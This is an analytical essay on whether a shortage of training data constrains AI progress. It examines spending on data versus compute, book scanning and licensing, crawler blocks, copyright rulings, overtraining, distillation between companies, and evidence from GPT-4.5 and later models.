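| Compute as a share of all costs | 70% | 57% | 62% |

The spending breakdowns for MiniMax and Z.ai don't list data separately. If data purchases are counted under other costs, they made up at most 27% of MiniMax's spending and 15% of Z.ai's. The true shares are probably much lower, because that category also includes everything else that is neither compute nor staff.

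A single compute contract can be larger than the entire market for data. Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two groups of data centres, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice the estimated sales of all data vendors, although either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

A shortage should attract money, as Villalobos and colleagues expected, and the growth in payments to experts fits that prediction. The low level of spending is harder to interpret. Suppose the quality of a model depends on compute, C, and data, D, as

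C^a × D^b

A developer with a fixed budget and constant prices for both inputs then does best by splitting its budget in the ratio a to b, whatever the prices are. If data and compute were equally important, as willdepue believes, developers should spend about the same on each. They spend far less on data, and even willdepue expects them to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data and trillions on compute.

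One explanation is that an extra dollar of data improves models less than an extra dollar of chips. But developers get most of their text free, so their spending greatly understates how much they depend on it. Some spending on data also appears in the accounts as compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and only about a tenth of it on the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models, and generating synthetic data, in unknown proportions. Finally, a developer can't spend money on an archive that its owner refuses to sell.

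Low spending on data is therefore weak evidence that data is plentiful. A rise in data's share of training budgets would be better evidence of a growing shortage, but the available figures don't show such a rise. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) reports that the cost of training a leading model was doubling every nine months in 2025. Sales of data have probably grown more slowly.

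### The price of text

Kandpal and Raffel also took 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and calculated what developers would have to pay people to write the same amount of training text from scratch. They assumed that the writers typed 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earned $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Under these assumptions, a 300,000-word textbook would cost $642 to write.

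Even so, for every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. For eight of the ten developers examined, the text would have cost more than a tenth of the company's annual revenue, and for three it would have cost more than all of it. By the same method, the 33 trillion tokens in V4-Pro's dataset would cost about $56 billion, or eight years of sales by all data vendors at the 2026 rate.

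The assumptions are deliberately low. By this method, the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, whereas its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. Kandpal and Raffel use the estimate to argue that developers should compensate writers. It is a poor guide to what developers would pay, because the text already exists and copying it costs almost nothing, so an owner might accept far less than the cost of writing it again. The estimate does show how much the free web has saved developers and how expensive it would be to commission a replacement.

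Books are a cheaper source. From early 2024, Anthropic ran a secret programme called Project Panama, in which contractors cut the spines off printed books and scanned the pages. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan* (Price, 2026) quotes the Washington Post's finding that the company spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within about a year, which suggests something like $10 a book.

A million books of 100,000 words each contain about 125 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of V4-Pro's dataset. Anthropic wanted them mainly for their quality. Its executives hoped books would teach Claude "how to write well" instead of imitating "low quality internet speak", according to *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026).

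In 2026 second-hand booksellers began receiving large orders for obscure titles. Sales by the Brooklyn dealer James Payne roughly doubled from a year earlier, according to Bilanz's *Alte Bücher werden in kleine Stücke zerlegt und für KI-Training genutzt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Buyers with names such as "Red Sparrow Project" ordered dozens or hundreds of books at once and did not haggle. Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026) describes a shop in New York State whose online orders rose from about three a day to dozens.

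Most of these buyers remain unidentified. Reporters for 404 Media hid a tracking device in one shipment and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said they cut up and scan books (*We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*). According to Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*, a company called 2077AI asked a Dutch dealer for a quote on 3,001 titles, mostly recent academic books, with delivery to China, but never explained why it wanted them. The book database ISBNdb advertised bulk purchases for AI training, then said that it had never bought or scanned a book for an AI company.

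Licences cost much more than second-hand copies. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year AI training licence worth $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. Reddit disclosed in its share prospectus that year that it had data licences worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. That price covers continuing access to new posts as well as old ones, so it doesn't convert easily into a price per token.

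The table compares these prices with the cost of the compute needed to train on the text, counting each book as 100,000 words. The compute costs use the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges for a chip's hourly price and the share of its peak speed that training achieves. At those values, the balanced run of 10^26 FLOP on 18 trillion tokens costs about $250 million.

| Item | Basis | Dollars per million tokens |
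|---|---|---|
| Compute to train on the text | $250 million for 18 trillion tokens | 14 |
| Second-hand books, cut and scanned | about $10 a book | 80 |
| New writing at the median minimum wage | $2.14 per thousand words | 1,700 |
| Licensed books | $5,000 a book for three years | 40,000 |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | $32 million for 40 million words | 640,000 |

Scanned books cost nearly six times as much per token as the compute to train on them once, but a developer can reuse the scans for every later model. Spread over ten models, the cost is $8 per million tokens for each. Licensed and commissioned text makes sense only in small amounts, or where each token is worth thousands of ordinary ones.

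### Websites that turn crawlers away

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A site's owner can request that particular crawlers stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training datasets, studied these restrictions in C4, a widely used collection of web text. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) reports that within a year owners had fully restricted at least 5% of C4's tokens. Among its most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. Some sites also restrict crawling in their terms of service, and these accounted for 45% of C4.

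These restrictions remove less text than the percentages suggest. Archives such as Common Crawl still hold pages they collected before the owners objected, so a new block mainly affects pages written or changed afterwards. Even if developers lost 45% of the whole stock, they would run out only about eight months sooner if datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, or 18 months sooner if they grew 1.5-fold. The loss of quality could matter more, because the sources developers value most are often the most restrictive.

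A robots.txt file is also only a request. Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that crawlers routinely ignore it. If so, it limits only the developers who choose to comply. Blocks by network companies are harder to evade. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on newly registered sites. It said more than a million customers had already chosen to block them.

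Cloudflare also began a trial in which sites can charge crawlers for each page. At one cent a page and an average of 1,750 tokens per page, a million tokens would cost about $6, and 18 trillion would cost about $100 million. That is about 40% of the compute cost of the balanced run of 10^26 FLOP. A large developer could afford it, but a university group or a non-profit archive could not. If most sites charged this much and sold to anyone who paid, the richest developers could still get the text, and the rest would have to use older collections.

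### What the courts have decided

American copyright law allows some uses of protected works without the owner's permission, under a doctrine called fair use. Judges consider, among other things, whether the use serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in a case that three authors had brought against Anthropic. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*, he found that training Claude on their books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books the company had bought, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library infringed copyright. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, according to the Authors Guild. It kept pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again, according to a passage of the order reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025).

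The first two parts of the ruling make books cheaper for developers. A company that can lawfully train on a $10 second-hand copy has little reason to pay $5,000 for a licence to the same text. Printed books also have no terms of service or crawler blocks, which may help explain the orders booksellers received in 2026.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims over about 500,000 works for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final court approval in July 2026. It comes to $3,000 a work, about 300 times the price of a second-hand copy. The settlement compensates for how Anthropic acquired the books, so it doesn't set a price for training on them. Anthropic can still buy and scan the same titles, so the settlement makes piracy more expensive without making any book unavailable. The total equals about five weeks of payments under the company's contract with SpaceX, but it could bankrupt a small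 developer that had copied the same books.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in Meta's favour, but on the much narrower ground that the writers who sued had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, partly because a model can flood the market with competing text. He expected companies to find a way to pay for the works if they were as necessary as the companies said. On his reasoning, writers with better evidence could force developers to buy licences, but developers who paid could still train on the books.

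The third case concerns a much smaller collection. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that copying 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a case, infringed copyright and was not fair use, according to the ABA Journal. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, also rejected the fair use defence in September 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The court distinguished the search tool from generative AI, so its ruling doesn't decide whether developers of language models need licences.

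According to Sterne Kessler, ROSS conceded at the appeal hearing that its product and Westlaw were, at some level, the same to a user. ROSS had earlier asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused to sell to a competitor. The ruling keeps ROSS from using the existing headnotes. The court decisions behind them are public, so a competitor can still write its own summaries, but it has to pay lawyers to repeat the work.

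None of these decisions makes text unavailable to every developer, but they could change its price by a large factor. Under Alsup's ruling, a million second-hand books cost about $10 million. If developers had to pay the HarperCollins rate instead, the same number of books would cost $5 billion for three years. Saueurs notes that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all face copyright suits from authors. Other courts do not have to follow Alsup or Chhabria.

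### How much more data a higher price brings

Tyler Cowen claims that the supply of data is elastic, meaning that it grows when buyers pay more. This is more accurate for some kinds of data than for others. No amount of money can add pages to the web of 2015. Developers can pay to regain access to sites that have blocked them and to encourage new writing, but the web as a whole grows much more slowly than training datasets do.

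Dealers supplied second-hand books quickly once buyers appeared. TechSpot reports that one dealer told 404 Media the orders were clearing out old stock. The buyers' indifference to price suggests they would have bought more titles at the same price if sellers had offered them, although haggling over a $10 book may not be worth the time. But higher prices only bring existing copies out of storage and don't create new titles. Google counted about 130 million distinct books in 2010. At 100,000 words each, they would hold about 16 trillion tokens, half as many as V4-Pro's dataset. Many of these books are also in languages or fields that developers have already covered well.

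A developer also needs only one copy of each title. According to FlowingData, the very large orders never include old books without an ISBN, the standard number publishers give each edition, so booksellers suspect the buyers are working through the full list of ISBNs. If so, each buyer will stop ordering when it reaches the end of the list.

Scanning can reduce the supply of books for everyone else, because cutting up a printed book to scan it destroys that copy. A bookseller in Edinburgh told reporters the loss would be substantial if a buyer destroyed the only surviving copy of an 18th-century edition. Anthropic says it does not buy or destroy rare or antiquarian books.

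Owners of private archives respond less predictably to price. A higher offer persuades some to sell, but it can also lead others to wait because they expect prices to keep rising. One commenter on willdepue's essay says that many publishers who licensed their text to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 regret it because they now value the text more highly. Thomson Reuters also had more to lose from a competitor than ROSS was likely to offer for a licence.

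The supply of expert work can grow most easily, because people can produce more of it within weeks. Mercor's annualised revenue roughly quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026, but revenue depends on both the amount of work and its price. If a 1% rise in price brings 2% more work, a fourfold increase in spending buys about 2.5 times as much work at 1.6 times the price. If a 1% rise brings only 0.5% more work, the same increase in spending buys about 1.6 times as much work at 2.5 times the price.

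Mercor's profit margins are weak evidence that the supply of experts is elastic. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子. If experts had been very hard to recruit, Mercor would probably have had to pay them a larger share of its revenue. The evidence is weak because the margin may have risen for another reason, such as Mercor charging AI companies higher prices.

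As models improve, raising pay could do less to increase the supply of training tasks. Almost any programmer could once write an exercise that a model failed. When only a few specialists can, developers have to compete for their time, and offering more money doesn't quickly produce more specialists. Nor does it speed up results that take years to appear. willdepue says that developers are already running short of hard tasks for reinforcement learning.

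The price of broad coverage depends heavily on how much data the learner needs. Forethought's plan would record 1,000 people in each job for four months, or about 333 working years (667,000 hours) per job. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. If a developer paid $50 an hour for the recordings, they would cost about $33 million per job and $27 billion for 800 jobs, less than the cost of two years of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. The real price could be lower, because the people recorded would already be earning a wage, or higher, because their employers would also want payment.

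That plan is meant for a learner about as efficient as a person. If a model needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person (2,000 years per job), the recordings would cost about $160 billion at the same hourly rate. At 10,000 times as much, they would cost $1.6 trillion, which is sixteen times willdepue's forecast for the industry's yearly spending on data.

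## How commercial choices and competition make data scarce

An AI company can run short of data even when the world has plenty. How much it needs depends partly on how it makes money, and how much it can get depends on what its competitors and customers do.

### Overtraining to save on running costs

Companies that expect heavy use of their models have a reason to overtrain smaller ones, because smaller models cost less to run. Overtraining requires more training text.

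The table compares two models that reach the same loss under the corrected Chinchilla law. The smaller one has the size and training text of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each model generates 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating that much in 2024.

| | Compute-optimal model | Overtrained model |
|---|---|---|
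| Parameters | 175 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 3.5 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Compute for training (FLOP) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Compute for a year of use (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Total (FLOP) | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The overtrained model takes 70% more compute to train but 60% less for each token it generates. The savings offset the extra training compute after about 100 days, and over the year the model uses a third less compute in total. However, it needs more than four times as much training text.

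This trade depends on text being almost free. If 10^26 FLOP costs $250 million, the year's saving is worth about $17 million, or $1.50 for each extra million tokens of text. Text from websites that charged crawlers one cent a page would cost about $6 per million tokens, and text from scanned books about $80. If the model were used ten times as much, the saving would rise to about $20 per million tokens. That would cover the crawler fees, but it would cover the books only if the company reused the scans for several models.

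Villalobos and colleagues built a model of how far a company would take this. It chooses a number of parameters N, a number of training tokens D and a price P to maximise

profit = I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

I is the number of tokens the company sells, 2N is the compute needed to produce each one, and 6ND is the compute for training. P is measured in the same units as compute, and the company has a fixed budget for training and running the model together. Sales depend on quality and price:

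I = I₀ / (G^r × P^h)

The constant I₀ sets the size of the market, and G is the sum of the two Chinchilla penalties, so a better model has a lower G. The exponent r sets how strongly customers respond to quality, and h sets how strongly they respond to price. If h is 1.1, halving the price slightly more than doubles sales, so revenue hardly changes. If h is 2, halving the price quadruples sales and doubles revenue, which makes a model that is cheap to run much more attractive.

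| Customer response | Best policy | Text used for the same training compute | Stock fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 7, h = 1.1 | Close to compute-optimal | 1× | 2028 |
| r = 7, h = 2 | About 5-fold overtraining | 2.2× | 2027 |
| r = 10, h = 2.4 | About 100-fold overtraining | 10× | 2025 |

Overtraining a model 100-fold means using 100 times as much text per parameter as is optimal for the compute. For the same compute, this takes only ten times as much text, because the model is also ten times smaller. That is why Villalobos and colleagues estimate that overtraining brings forward the date when text runs out by only three years.

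The 2025 date was wrong, since the largest disclosed datasets of 2026 contain about a tenth of the effective stock. A likely reason is that a company can overtrain its small models heavily with text it already has, and needs more only when it overtrains its largest. Meta, for example, trained three Llama models on about 15 trillion tokens each. That was nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the version with 8 billion parameters, while Epoch AI lists 214 for Llama 3 70B and 39 for Llama 3.1 405B.

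The ratio of training tokens to parameters has still risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that tokens per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025 among models whose parameters anyone can download, reaching about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Part of the increase comes from sparse designs, in which only some parameters are active. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, but only 22 per parameter when all its parameters are counted.

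A company that overtrains could respond to a shortage of text by going back to larger models. In the example, a developer limited to 3.5 trillion tokens could offer the same quality, but each answer would take 2.5 times as much compute. At first, a shortage might make AI more expensive without making the best models worse. It would slow research only if running the larger models took chips away from research.

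### Shared text and exclusive archives

Any number of developers can train on the same web page, and willdepue thinks leading models have resembled one another because their developers used largely the same internet. Pre-training pushes a model to match how often each word follows others in its text. If "pepper" follows "salt and" 80% of the time, a model gets the lowest loss by giving "pepper" a probability of 80%, whatever its design. Two models that predict the same text well must therefore make similar predictions.

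Companies also buy similar chips, so willdepue expects private data to become the main difference between them. The essay attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to teams that collected specialised text and built practice tasks for those fields.

The advantage a company gets from private data may not last. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Either company can hire security experts and build exercises for its models. Private data is more likely to give a model a lasting advantage when it comes from a single owner, such as a publisher with a century of technical records.

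The owner of an archive may earn more by selling to one developer than to several. Suppose the archive would add $20 million to each of three developers' profits if they all had it, but $100 million to the profits of one that had it alone. Selling to all three could bring the owner at most $60 million, while an exclusive contract could bring up to $100 million. The owner would choose the exclusive contract, and the other two developers would lack data they could have used without impeding anyone else's training.

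### Copying from a better model

A competitor may not need the archive if it can get answers from the model trained on that data. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, passes on some of what the first model learned.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting another 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In a September advisory, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much the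 practice contributes to Chinese AI. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, replied that distillation is a widely used industry technique (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

Copying a model by training on its outputs takes surprisingly little text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Even 100 billion tokens is only 0.3% of the text DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Paying people the median minimum wage to write 100 billion tokens would cost around $170 million, and experts would charge far more.

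Companies can block suspicious accounts, but they have less control over conversations that customers pass on. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls buying such conversations from third parties an elusive route. Copyright may not help either. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) raises the concern that the law may not protect text that a model wrote.

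Distillation weakens the incentive to pay for data because it helps competitors catch up sooner. Suppose a dataset costs $100 million and adds $10 million a month to a company's profits until competitors catch up. With a lead of two years, the company earns $240 million and the purchase pays off. If competitors catch up in four months, it earns only $40 million, $60 million less than the dataset cost. Customers of every company might still gain more than $100 million in total from the better models, but the buyer can't collect that money.

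Customers do switch to cheaper models. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The ranking exaggerates American companies' losses, because most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter.

Sales of expert data have nevertheless grown quickly, so copying through distillation has not removed the incentive to buy it. A lead of a few months may be valuable enough to justify buying the data when revenue is growing fast. Companies might have spent more without distillation, but nobody can observe what they would have bought.

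A developer can also choose not to copy. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned the company's researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If the report is right, at least one large developer expected copying to help considerably.

### Whether a short lag shows that data drives progress

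In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that AI progress comes mainly from data, citing how quickly competitors catch up. He observes that open-weight models are only four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy data through a model's public interface, he argues, but not its developer's training tricks, so catching up would be harder if the tricks were responsible for most progress.

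The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, which covers models released from January to May 2026. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it had widened slightly since October 2025.

Other tests show longer lags. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the overall figure may make imitators look closer than they are.

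Even if the lag really is four months, that would not prove Patel's conclusion, because methods spread too. Epoch AI points out that researchers change jobs, talk to one another and reconstruct ideas from hints. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less compute. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which one company makes an advance and others work out how it was done, partly through distillation.

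Distillation can also pass on improvements that didn't come from data. If a company improved its model with a better algorithm, the model's answers would improve, and a competitor that trained on them would gain part of the benefit without knowing the algorithm. Progress could therefore come mostly from methods or compute even if models are easy to copy.

A rough calculation shows how much copying is needed to explain the lag. Epoch AI estimates that many Chinese and open-model developers have a tenth as much compute as the leader. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, and Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better techniques reduce the compute needed for a given performance about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends increase effective compute 12.5-fold a year, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about 11 months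 without any special help from copying.

To get there in four months, it would have to reduce the compute it needs by a further factor of 4.3, or by 2.3 for a lag of seven months. This fits Epoch AI's tentative judgement, based on separate evidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold. But copied methods could produce the same saving, and we can't tell from the lag which of the two was responsible.

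Distillation also has limits. A model with 32 billion parameters that learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, against 79.8% for R1. Developers who want strong reasoning on many kinds of task probably still need their own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that copying narrows a tenfold gap but probably doesn't close it.

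### Firms that keep their records

Many companies outside AI have records that developers want, and they have a good reason not to share them. A manufacturer that shares its process data may help train a model that its competitors can also use. Forethought proposes two deals that could persuade the manufacturer to share its data.

An AI company can buy the data owner's advantage outright for more than the owner's expected future profits, perhaps paying in its own shares. Or it can train a model on the owner's records for the owner's exclusive use, so that the owner's expertise exists in a model as well as in its employees.

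An outright sale can fail even when both sides would gain. Owners may overestimate what their records are worth, or overstate it to get a better price, and chief executives may want to keep running an independent business. Forethought compares this to countries that go to war because they disagree about who would win, even though both would be better off settling.

It also gives an example in which selling is difficult even if everyone agrees on the values. The three companies in a sandwich industry supply bread, butter and cheese, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4 of that. Each company would therefore need at least $4 to sell rather than hold out, or $12 in total, but there is only $9 to share.

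Each company would like the other two to sell first, but two sellers would be left with $1 between them instead of the $2 they had before. A contract that took effect only if all three signed would remove the temptation to wait, because a company that refused would keep earning only $1. Such a contract is harder to arrange when the records belong to thousands of firms. Forethought is unsure how often real industries resemble the example.

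Exclusive training avoids this problem, but the model learns from fewer cases. If a certain accident happens once a year at each of 50 factories, a model trained on data from all of them gets 50 examples a year instead of one. Distrust is another obstacle. A commenter on willdepue's essay expects most large firms to insist that AI companies retain none of their data, and to change supplier at any sign of a breach.

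Employees may also object, and privacy law may delay the use of customers' records. Forethought thinks the law is a weak barrier, because companies already give sensitive data to cloud providers and could keep the training inside their own systems. Forethought expects competition to overcome most refusals, but hospitals, government offices and monopolies face less competitive pressure.

### Who runs short first

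The largest AI companies are the most likely to run out of public text, because only they have enough compute to use it all. A university with 10^22 FLOP needs about 0.18 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule, far less than the 13 to 52 trillion that remain in Common Crawl after filtering. More ordinary web text would not help the university train a better model with that compute.

Universities and start-ups are more likely than large companies to lack expert demonstrations, recent licensed text and records of how people use AI products. A dataset costs the same however many customers its buyer has, so a $100 million dataset costs ten cents per user for a company with a billion users and $100 per user for one with a million.

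Large companies can also generate more data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites guesses that generating data takes about 20% of an AI company's compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. If a fifth of that went to generating data, Anthropic would spend about $8 billion a year on it at that rate, more than willdepue's estimate of data vendors' total annual sales.

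Smaller developers can learn from the leaders' models, an advantage the top developer lacks because it has no better model to copy. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, using a method that included some distillation. If leading companies stopped selling access to their best models, they would protect their data but give up revenue, and open projects would lose a cheap source of training material.

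New entrants have the least access to data, but the limits on leading companies matter most for the best models. An entrant may fail because it lacks a licensed archive without slowing the field. If the leader can't get a kind of data, there may be no company ahead of it that can.

### Data that nobody has reason to buy

A data shortage at individual companies can become a shortage for the whole field, even when the data would be worth its cost. Suppose a set of factory recordings costs $300 million to make and would add $50 million to the profits of each of ten developers. Together they would gain $500 million, but no developer would pay $300 million on its own to gain $50 million.

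A data vendor could solve the problem by making the recordings once and selling them to all ten developers for $40 million each. But if seven developers wait and distil their competitors' models instead, the vendor can sell only three copies, for $120 million, and won't make the recordings. No developer then gets the data, even though the methods and the factories both exist.

Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way" around such obstacles. That is most plausible when one company is large enough that its own use of the data would be profitable, or when a buyer can use the data for a long time before competitors catch up. It is least plausible for expensive data with many small uses, such as measurements of rare diseases or records of how old machinery fails.

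Governments and charities can pay for data of this kind because they don't need to keep it from competitors. willdepue suggests a census of missing data and laws covering data from research funded by public grants. Biology already has a successful example. Laboratories around the world had put protein structures into a public archive, so DeepMind could train AlphaFold 2 on them without paying for the measurements.

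## Whether recent progress came from more data or better methods

If a data shortage was already slowing AI, the effect should be visible in models released since 2024. By then, the largest disclosed datasets held about as much good text as developers could filter from Common Crawl. One episode at OpenAI seemed to confirm that the supply of text had begun to limit progress.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

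In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It gave a dwindling supply of high-quality text as one reason. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. In a recorded conversation OpenAI published that April, Alex Paino of the pre-training team said that compute had been the company's main limit up to GPT-4, but that data had become much more of a limit with GPT-4.5. Daniel Selsam, who also worked on the model, expected compute to keep growing faster than data, so that developers would need algorithms that learn more from the same text.

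Test results also point to a smaller gain than usual for GPT-4.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into one scale of ability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. Until April 2024, the best models gained about 0.35 points a year. At that rate, GPT-4.5, released almost two years after GPT-4, would have scored 0.69 points higher than GPT-4, but it scored only 0.49 points higher.

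Pre-training had not stopped improving, however. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and then to 0.876 for GPT-4.5, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The second drop was less than half the first. But the Chinchilla law predicts diminishing returns even for a developer with unlimited text, so the smaller drop doesn't prove a shortage of data. The developers' account is better evidence that data limited GPT-4.5.

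### Gains without better pre-training

When GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI's o1 already scored higher. o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The table combines the loss figures with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses, both as oaoage reports them.

| Model | Released | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
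| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which had better pre-training, gained only 10 points. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

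The overall pace of progress rose as well. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the leading models gained 0.35 points a year until April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. The same procedure found a speed-up in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so this result is weak evidence by itself. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that a separate measure, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, began to improve 40% faster in October 2024. Reasoning models arrived at roughly the same time, though the first appeared several months after April 2024.

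The faster pace seems to have lasted. Two capability indices stayed on trend in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a note by the evaluation organisation METR.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI has since reached a loss of about 0.76, which would have taken more than five years from GPT-4.5 at the earlier rate. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these figures as confirmation that pre-training still has room to improve.

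Outsiders can only guess at what changed. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, engineering problems may have held back GPT-4.5's successors more than a shortage of text did. Another possibility is that the training data included more or better code. OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its own code, so a model trained on such data could do well on that measure without improving as much elsewhere.

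The public web was growing by at most 10% a year, so its growth can't explain a sevenfold change. If a shortage of web text held back GPT-4.5, OpenAI got around it within two years by using other data, better methods or both.

In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggests that each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Both had access to the same public web throughout, so on this reading the speedups came from a change in method.

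Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI tools that help its researchers write code. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*), so outsiders can't easily check which explanation is right.

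### Estimating progress that compute does not explain

Two prominent accounts of this progress appear to conflict. In June 2026 Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI had improved mainly because developers added more and better data, and the compute to produce it. In December Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress was the main reason capabilities had grown in recent years.

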